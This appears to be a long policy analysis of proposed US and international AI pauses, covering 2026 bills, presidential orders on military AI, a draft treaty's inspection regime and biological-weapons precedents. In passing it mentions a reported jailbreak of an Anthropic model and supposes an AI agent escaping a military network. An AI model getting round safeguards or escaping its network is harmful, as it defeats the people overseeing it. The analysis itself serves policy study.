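Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a leading AI company to shut down or slow a model that the government considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would not pause anything by itself. Companies would have to build the means to carry out such orders and report incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the bill.

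The bill's tests of outside customers and revenue exclude a model that an agency trains for itself. A contractor that sells to the Pentagon does have an outside customer, so coverage of its model would depend on whether the model had earned $500 million the year before. In 2025 the Pentagon signed AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. A model built only for a contract of that size would fall outside the bill, however capable it was.

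The pause would probably cover a commercial model that the Pentagon also used. Suppose Homeland Security ordered Google to shut down Gemini, which runs in some classified settings under the April agreement. Google might be unable to switch off a copy on a network it could not reach. If the Pentagon wanted to keep that copy running, the two departments would take their dispute to the president, to whom both report.

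The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the superintelligence bill. It sets up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. Under the bill, "no person" may deploy such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce without meeting the developers' duties, which include handing over details of training and design. The minimum fine is $1 million a day.

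An agency could rely on the presumption about "person" here too, and could add that running its own model on its own network is not commerce. A contractor that sold the model could not easily make the commerce argument. If Congress wanted to bring classified models into the programme, the Energy Department could test them without a new institution, since it already handles nuclear weapons secrets and employs people with the right clearances.

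### The argument over China

Critics of a domestic pause say it would hand the lead to China. Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead "by a lot". According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The moratorium bill's list of supportive quotations cites Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Amodei, but both supported slowing down only if other countries did the same.

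Some people who want to ban superintelligence share the objection. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls a domestic ban on data centres "unilateral disarmament". The group supports banning superintelligence even in one country alone, because a system that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it. A country that banned data centres would also give up their many other uses. The Sanders and Casar bill combines both kinds of restriction. If superintelligence is uncontrollable, a country loses nothing by renouncing it first, but a pause at 10^25 operations would also stop controllable models that an army would find valuable.

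The sponsors answer that the United States should restrain itself and negotiate at the same time. Their bill would have the new department work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and would support those agreements with export controls. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits on AI with President Xi, who was in Washington that week. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compared this to Cold War agreements. He also rejected leaving companies to act on their own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

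Cold War history gives the sponsors some support. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, and in 1963 they signed one that banned most kinds of test. But the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, and the United States soon followed. All three had stopped at about the same time, and other countries could detect most large tests from a distance. Under the bill, the United States would stop first, and a training run is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

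The sponsors' reply is weakest on the length of the pause. Scher and his colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up after about six months of a US-only pause, and setting up the new department could easily take longer than that. Export controls might slow Chinese companies, but those companies would still have the chips they already owned and those made in China. The sponsors could reduce the risk by adding a date on which the pause would lapse unless China had joined, though Beijing would then know how long it had to wait.

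### Where the bills stand

None of the four bills had become law by the end of November 2026, and both versions of the superintelligence bill were still in committee. All four will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Casar and Sanders said before the midterms that their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both houses, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original sponsor, has since asked for a pause to be at the top of the agenda "on day 1".

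Winning both houses is not enough to pass it. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority block a vote. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

The data centre moratorium may have more public support. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise, so the results are weak evidence of their views on AI research. The measures would also do little to slow the Pentagon, because local planning rules generally do not bind the federal government on its own land.

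Bills with sponsors from both parties have a better chance of passing. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Kill Switch Act and the Risk Evaluation Act each have a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, but neither would likely stop an agency from training its own model.

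## The 2026 US orders on military AI

President Trump signed two documents in the first week of June 2026 that any American pause would have to take into account. Under an executive order of 2 June, companies can choose to let the government review their strongest models before release. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed on 5 June, requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. If a pause exempted the military, the armed forces would still have to follow that requirement.

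### Review before release

The executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. The NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" based on its results on a classified benchmark of hacking skill. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that a company cannot refuse the label, even though it can decline the review.

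An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for the review. Trump refused to sign it in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said that 30 days would let companies comply without delaying their releases. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models, so Congress would have to add a power to stop a training run before the review could support a pause.

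The order also moves testing closer to the military. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under the June order, the officials designing the new review only have to consult the Commerce Department. Every company that takes part gives a military agency early access to its best model. The order calls for restrictions on how the government uses that access but leaves the details to a later framework.

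The public has not seen that framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials went through a draft with the companies on 4 August and that the White House had no plans to publish it. A week later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the standards were still classified and no agreements had been announced. According to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, replied that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

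Chilson's distinction makes sense. A company that knew the test questions could train a model to pass or fail, but knowing who decides and by when would not help it cheat. Even so, a secret benchmark would cause trouble in a pause, because if Congress made "covered frontier model" the limit, foreign governments could not tell which American models had to stop.

### The June directive to Anthropic

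The directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came on 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out mandatory licensing. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the directive limited the models to US nationals, which excluded even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the government claimed to have found a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way for users to get round the model's safeguards. The company thought the flaw too minor to justify the directive. Forlini reports that access returned after Anthropic worked with officials on the models' security.

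The directive relied on existing export controls, so a president can stop the release of a frontier model quickly without a pause law. Albergotti argued that applying the same rule to every lab could make frontier models unprofitable to develop, and perhaps even illegal, because so many of the researchers are foreign. The limits ended before anyone could test his claim.

A limit based on nationality also works as an exemption because of how it defines who is covered. The US government gives security clearances almost entirely to its own citizens, so the directive would have let people on classified projects keep using the models. This probably made little difference in June, because Anthropic suspended the models altogether and the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The exemption would matter more if the government used export controls in the same way against a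 company that the Pentagon relied on.

### Whether the September accord reaches classified work

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method.

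The long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* do not mention the armed forces or classified work. The companies' promises cover their models "during training and deployment", which, read literally, would include a model trained for the Pentagon. But an auditor without a security clearance could not see how the Pentagon used it, and the accord would not cover a model that an agency trained for itself. The companies also promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This would probably allow a cyberattack ordered by a general, because the attack would be intended.

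### What NSPM-11 tells the agencies to do

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for slowing military AI with bureaucracy, and promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Agencies must give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". They had 120 days, until early October, to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers. Officials also had to plan high-security computing facilities for AI and an AI testing range. A classified annex was due by 3 September, so a foreign government considering a joint pause would know that part of American policy on military AI was secret, and might well assume the worst.

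The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year, and must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets the clause on ending contracts as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

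These terms would interfere with a voluntary pause more than with a legal one, because statutes override the memorandum. If the leading companies agreed among themselves to withdraw a model that had turned out to be dangerous, they could not switch off the military's copies unless the government agreed. Officers could still shut the model down, but the engineers who built it, who probably understand the danger better, would have to persuade them first.

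A company that withheld new models from all its customers might also worry about its contracts, since the policy is to get frontier models to the military without delay. But one pause would hardly amount to a repeated pattern of conduct, and the policy is addressed to agencies, not to suppliers.

### How it differs from the 2024 memorandum

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. The table compares them on the points that matter most for a pause.

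| | October 2024 memorandum | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A civilian institute led voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models, while other agencies ran classified ones | Defence and intelligence agencies write methods for testing the systems they use |
| Limits on use | A companion framework banned some uses and required extra checks on others | General bans on unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias, with a governance policy to follow |
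| Suppliers | No rule against remote shutdown | Companies must not be able to disable systems without approval |
| Computing | Agencies to build sites capable of frontier AI where appropriate | Officials to plan high-security AI sites |
| Secret part | Classified annex | Classified annex |

Experts disagree about how much has changed. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sees more continuity than change. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), written four days after the signing, the privacy group EPIC objects that the new memorandum dropped the framework of banned and high-impact uses without replacing it. Some of the checks may come back, because NSPM-11 ordered a governance policy within 90 days that is consistent, to the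 extent appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies. The memorandum does not require the policy to ban any particular use.

On training, Horowitz's view fits the documents better. Biden (2024) warned in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* that the country risked losing ground to competitors if it did not adopt AI with "responsible speed". He told agencies to prepare facilities for frontier models, and neither he nor Trump limited the models that agencies could train. Restoring the 2024 memorandum would bring back some limits on use but would not bring the military into a pause.

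### The rules on autonomous weapons

NSPM-11 also ordered a revision of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) by 3 September. The 2023 text requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces use them. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked what would prevent this if the Pentagon shortened testing or reduced human judgement. No revised directive seems to have appeared by the start of December.

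Other Pentagon documents suggest that the revision might give AI a larger role. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles, approved in April, for a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor it. People start the actions now. The Pentagon says that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

Hegseth has also started Project Agincourt to field autonomous systems faster. It should lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. As of 2 December, the project's leaders had just set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

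The directive deals with weapons, so it would not settle whether an army may train a general-purpose model. Weapons and general-purpose models overlap when such a model helps to choose targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon accepted this, a frontier model used for targeting might need a weapons review, but the review would come after the model had been trained.

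The Pentagon's rules for AI depend on staff being able to apply them. In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage, but the survey weakens the argument that military AI can safely stay outside a pause because the military regulates itself.

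### How far the military depends on commercial models

In his half of the article with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own and that the government "cannot replicate" the technology. The White House's memorandum supports him. It directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and to develop their own only where security or the mission rules that out. It also sets a goal of closing the gap between the AI available to the public and to national security staff, which suggests that the military is behind. The memorandum is unclassified, so it would not reveal a secret model that was ahead, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

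The Pentagon's agreement with Google in April was one of several for classified networks. In May the Pentagon announced more, with companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. It depends on these companies most for general-purpose models. Many of its 300 projects do narrower jobs, such as spotting targets or sorting surveillance images, and usually need far fewer than 10^25 operations of training. A pause at that threshold would not affect most of them.

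However, a pause that barred fine-tuning, as the superintelligence bill does, would stop the Pentagon from adapting large models to its own data. MIT Technology Review reported in March that the Pentagon was planning secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified information. An exemption would be most useful to the Pentagon for this work, much of which the companies would do.

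Pentagon rules that took effect in September require approved AI coding services to guarantee that they will not train outside models on government data or prompts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Similar terms could keep a classified model's files out of a company's commercial products, but the company's engineers could still use what they had learned.

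An exemption that covered only government agencies would therefore leave them without new models. At the release pace of early 2026, a year's pause would mean about seven missed models from each leading supplier. The military could accept this if China's army was also getting nothing new. Otherwise the Pentagon would push to let its contractors keep training models. The companies would have good reason to compete for those contracts, because the winners could keep their teams together and would probably end the pause ahead of their rivals.

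Congress could make this less attractive by requiring the government to own every model trained under the exemption and by banning commercial versions. The government could also try to train the models itself. NSPM-11 provides for some of what it would need, including secure computing sites, special powers to hire AI specialists, and a "strategic reserve" of outside experts it could call on. Crowell & Moring note that the memorandum does not specify how the reserve would work, or whether companies that want Pentagon contracts would come to be expected to join. The sites depend on money from Congress and would take time to build, so a short pause might end before the government had trained anything.

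### Attempts by Congress to limit military AI

Two Senate bills, S. 4113 and S. 4656, would put limits on the Pentagon's use of AI into law. The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed in March, would bar the Pentagon from letting AI kill without human authorisation, using it for mass surveillance of Americans, or using it to launch nuclear weapons. The Pentagon could obey all three limits and still train the largest model in the world, because they apply only to how it uses AI. Like the pause bills, S. 4113 and S. 4656 will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

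The annual defence authorisation bill has better prospects, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Nguyen wants lawmakers to use it to write NSPM-11's main safeguards into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but committee approval is an early step. The two houses usually agree on a final bill in December, and they often drop provisions that only one of them wants.

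Lawmakers have also tried to find out when the Pentagon waives its own rules. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogues AI legislation, lists a provision requiring the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any waiver of Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. The notice may have a classified annex. A similar requirement would suit waivers from a pause, because some legislators could see how often officials granted them without the public learning what the projects were.

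Getting the same information from contractors has become harder. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, Crowell & Moring reports. Contractors must also withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. If a company were training a model under a military exemption, a congressional committee asking about it might get only the documents the White House was willing to release.

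## Proposals for an international halt or slowdown

An American law could stop American companies but not Chinese ones, so people who want a long pause usually want a treaty. The most detailed draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft has no military exemption, but it allows lighter inspections at sensitive military sites. The United States and China would largely decide how light those inspections were.

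### What the draft treaty would stop

Each state would promise not to train models above the limits and not to let anyone else do so on its territory. This promise would cover militaries because they are part of the state, whereas the superintelligence bill in Congress leaves open whether they are covered. The limit would be 10^24 operations for a new model, a tenth of the bill's threshold, and 10^23 for further training of an existing model. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 operations would have to show officials the training code and data, then get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

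Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in training methods cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. They would therefore also restrict research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. Research on narrow applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, could continue.

Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. States would have 120 days to register their clusters, including the location and number of chips, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

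An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections, but either country could veto its decisions.

### What an army could still do

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Using existing models | Allowed, at a declared site if the cluster is larger than 16 H100s |
| Further training of an existing model, up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
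| Further training of an existing model, from 10^22 to 10^23 operations | Allowed if both inspectors approve |
| Training a new model, from 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed if both inspectors approve |
| Training a new model above 10^24 operations | Banned unless the technical body makes an exception |
| Research into better general-purpose training methods | Banned or closely monitored |

The draft's allowance for further training is quite generous. By the usual rule of thumb, 10^22 operations are enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion more tokens, or very roughly 25 million pages. An army could therefore adapt today's models to a large secret archive without seeking permission, whereas the superintelligence bill would bar fine-tuning. The draft sets its limits per run, so negotiators would need a rule for counting the total compute of several runs on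 the same model.

The draft contains little about weapons. Armed forces could keep using existing models to pick targets or plan cyberattacks. They could also develop, within the training limits, narrow systems such as image recognition for drones.

The technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, and the draft's examples are medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A defence ministry could apply for a waiver, but its rival could veto the request. This avoids the problem of officials approving their own government's projects, but it probably means that no American or Chinese military project would ever get a waiver.

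### Inspecting a classified data centre

Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among the clusters that need monitoring. This would include El Capitan, the machine that simulates American nuclear weapons. The technical body would have to give everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing, so China would receive El Capitan's inspection results.

The drafters expect armies and intelligence agencies to object. They suggest more automated monitoring at sensitive sites and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Someone would still have to verify that the chips were not training a forbidden model. They concede that other states might see this different treatment as unfair.

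Inspectors could limit AI training without exposing secrets by installing slow cables between chips and sealing them. Chips that train a large model together need fast links because they constantly exchange results, while answering users' questions takes much less bandwidth. The slow cables would therefore make large training runs impractical, and no one would have to read the data on the machines.

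Slow cables could work for a cluster that only answers analysts' questions, but they would cripple El Capitan, because physics simulations, like AI training, need fast links. For such machines the draft suggests restricting the numerical precision of the chips instead. AI training mostly uses less precise arithmetic than weapons simulations do, so inspectors might be able to block training and still allow the simulations. Either restriction needs protection against tampering, and a security officer would be reluctant to have a foreign-approved camera in a room full of classified machines. Slow cables may also become a less reliable safeguard, because developers increasingly train a model by having it attempt tasks and adjusting it according to the results, and generating the attempts looks much like ordinary use.

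Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that tamper-resistant monitoring would take two to five years to develop, so inspectors would have to be on site continuously at first. If the technical body could not tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. An army would therefore have to admit inspectors or lose the use of its clusters.

The American and Chinese governments could probably veto the order, which would let their armies avoid it. Either government could also block surprise inspections, including those of its own bases. The draft allows up to 20 of these a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but the council must approve each one by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, makes inspections harder to block, because its council needs a three-quarters majority to stop one. Even so, no state is known to have requested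 such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

In practice, the draft would let two countries exempt themselves. But if one used its veto, the other government would suspect the worst and could act on its own evidence.

The proposal also relies on whistleblowers to report work inside military sites. Under it, secrecy agreements could not stop anyone from reporting a violation, and other countries would offer informants asylum. The United States would be promising not to punish an NSA employee who revealed an illegal training run to officials required to share the information with China. It is hard to imagine the Senate approving that, or China accepting the equivalent.

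### States that stay out or leave

Treaty members would generally not sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the treaty. If any state, member or not, seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites as precedents.

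Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but bombing an American or Chinese military data centre could start a nuclear war. The threat of bombing is therefore least believable against the two countries most able to run a dangerous secret programme. Generals could also argue for an exemption on the grounds that they need the best AI to enforce the pause on everyone else.

A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or destroy its AI clusters. The drafters acknowledge that they found little precedent for this. They also mention a stronger option, having the United States and China install kill switches in each other's clusters. NSPM-11 forbids even American suppliers from switching off military AI without approval, so the Pentagon would be very unlikely to give China that power.

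Finke proposes an agreement that is easier to leave. The members of NATO and China would limit training for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke assumes that no party could switch off another's chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He reviewed eight comparable treaties or groups of treaties and found that none specified when its restrictions would no longer be needed.

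### Who would be ahead at the end

Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China when the agreement starts. That lead might not last, because the agreement limits computing power but not research, and either country could still advance by finding better methods. Companies that expected the limit to lapse could also start preparing before the end date.

An exempt military programme could matter much more than a seven-month lead. Suppose that civilian developers obey the limit of 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft, while an army uses the exempt cluster of 50,000 chips from the earlier illustration. Its model would have about 1.6 × 10^26 operations of training, or 160 times the civilian limit. If better methods cut the necessary operations to a third each year, that advantage is worth:

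ln 160 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.6 years of improvement in methods

The conversion is rough, because the trend might not hold over such a large difference. The result also depends heavily on the limit. Finke has a much higher limit in mind, roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. A cluster of 50,000 chips might not exceed that, so the army would need a far larger exemption to gain anything.

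The exemption would also weaken Finke's four-month notice period, which assumes that a newcomer has to build a data centre first. A government already running a military cluster would not need to build one.

A military exemption would make it harder for governments to tell who was ahead. People can estimate the gap between American and Chinese companies because they can test the companies' models. Nobody outside a classified programme can test its models, so each side would have to guess at the other's progress when deciding whether to renew the agreement. A cautious government would probably overestimate its rival's progress and leave the agreement early.

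### Amodei's plan and the value of a lead

Amodei wants a slowdown, not a halt, and writes that "Progress will still seem fast." In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes Amodei's plan as having three stages. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies. Then companies in the United States and other democracies would coordinate, and eventually there would be some coordination with China.

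This order fits Amodei's view of China. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, freelance policy adviser Falcucci quotes Amodei's essay as calling China a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". Falcucci thinks this language makes it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate. He would rather emphasise what both countries stand to lose, as in the Cold War talks on limiting strategic weapons, which Amodei also mentions.

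In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in, for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

The answer to Bauschard's question affects how much an army needs an exemption. If a few months' lead in models matters a lot in battle, a government will want proof that its rival has stopped before stopping its own classified work. Amodei's plan would not provide that proof in its early stages, because it starts with evaluators in private companies and adds China last. The evaluators might see a model that a company trained for the Pentagon, but not one that an agency trained itself.

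A lead could also be useful in negotiations. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead, partly for leverage in international talks and partly to gain time to manage the risks. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. These positions are partly compatible, but a larger lead makes a freeze less attractive to the country behind. A military exemption might make China more willing to sign, since its armed forces could keep trying to catch up, and the United States less willing for the same reason.

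### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The official talks are much more modest than any of these plans. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

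Neither Trump nor Xi proposed a pause. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel, and said it respected the American wording on "super intelligence" without adopting it.

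China also wants a larger role for the United Nations. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said that the UN should be central to governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a passage that Alberto quotes, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. Beijing might prefer a treaty with a two-member council to American export controls, but such a treaty would not fit well with its call for the UN to be central.

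The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested that the dialogue could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These topics concern outside threats to both governments and do not include the AI their own militaries are building. Biden and Xi did address one military question in November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

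The United States and China are further apart on military AI more broadly. In a 2021 position paper for UN arms talks, China asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, while NSPM-11 promises a decisive and lasting American advantage. China's paper sounds more favourable to restraint, although a country that is behind loses less by asking the leader to hold back. China also did not join the United States and about 60 other countries in endorsing principles for responsible military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

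The incident channel between the US and China could eventually cover military work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said each country would first have to require its big AI companies to report serious incidents. Rules for companies would not cover accidents in classified programmes. Those might be the most important accidents to report, because an AI agent that escaped from a military network could easily look like an attack. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

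### Whether anyone could check a deal

Sceptics think verification would fail even if both governments signed. The Internet Governance Project doubts that rivals would admit each other's inspectors, and some of Scher and colleagues' own figures support the sceptics. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A site with 1,000 of these chips would be too small for satellites to find reliably, but could exceed 10^24 operations in 12 days.

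Better methods would make detection harder by reducing the number of chips needed. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a job that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 370 in three years and about 40 in five, few enough to fit in a single room. The restrictions on research are meant to prevent such improvements, but the drafters admit that a small research effort might involve only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

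Exempt military research may be even more worrying than exempt training. A model on a classified network may stay there, but researchers change jobs and methods leak. Each improvement an army discovered would eventually reduce the number of chips anyone else needed to violate the pause.

The drafters reply that a big secret project would leave traces. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and even classified programmes have probably bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace. Scher and colleagues also estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Foreign intelligence services might notice if many of them disappeared into military jobs. But the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can hide a large workforce for years.

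The proposed treaty deliberately sets a low limit on training, at 10^24 operations. A state that secretly trained one model slightly above the limit would break the treaty, but it would probably still be far from superintelligence. Inspectors would have some time to catch a programme as it grew, unless it grew at a site they could not enter.

The sceptics are probably right that no inspection system could rule out a small secret laboratory. They have a weaker case against checking large clusters, including military ones, and governments could start with those. Fist and colleagues recommend developing verification technology now so that governments that distrust each other could make agreements later. Scher and colleagues describe early steps in which the two powers would notify each other of large training runs and confidentially disclose the locations and capacities of their data centres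 every year. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under a 1991 treaty, while they were still aiming those weapons at each other.

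## Exemptions for defence and urgent work in biology

Biologists have worked under rules like these for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but lets states work on protection against them, and almost nobody has been able to check what states do under that exemption. The American funding pause of 2014 stopped some virus experiments but let urgent ones continue. It was fairly easy to enforce, but it applied only to the government's own money.

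### A ban that depends on purpose

According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. Article I bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", according to the text posted online by NTI, a Washington group working on nuclear and biological threats. Prophylactic means preventing disease, and protective work includes defence against a biological attack, so an army may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine for its soldiers.

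The drafters could hardly have banned activities instead. Testing a vaccine and making a weapon both start with growing the same bacteria in the same equipment, so a ban on growing them would have stopped the vaccine too. Quantity gives some indication of purpose, because a vaccine laboratory needs very little anthrax and an arsenal needs tonnes. But the treaty sets no limits on quantity, and a weapons programme at the research stage needs no more anthrax than a vaccine laboratory does.

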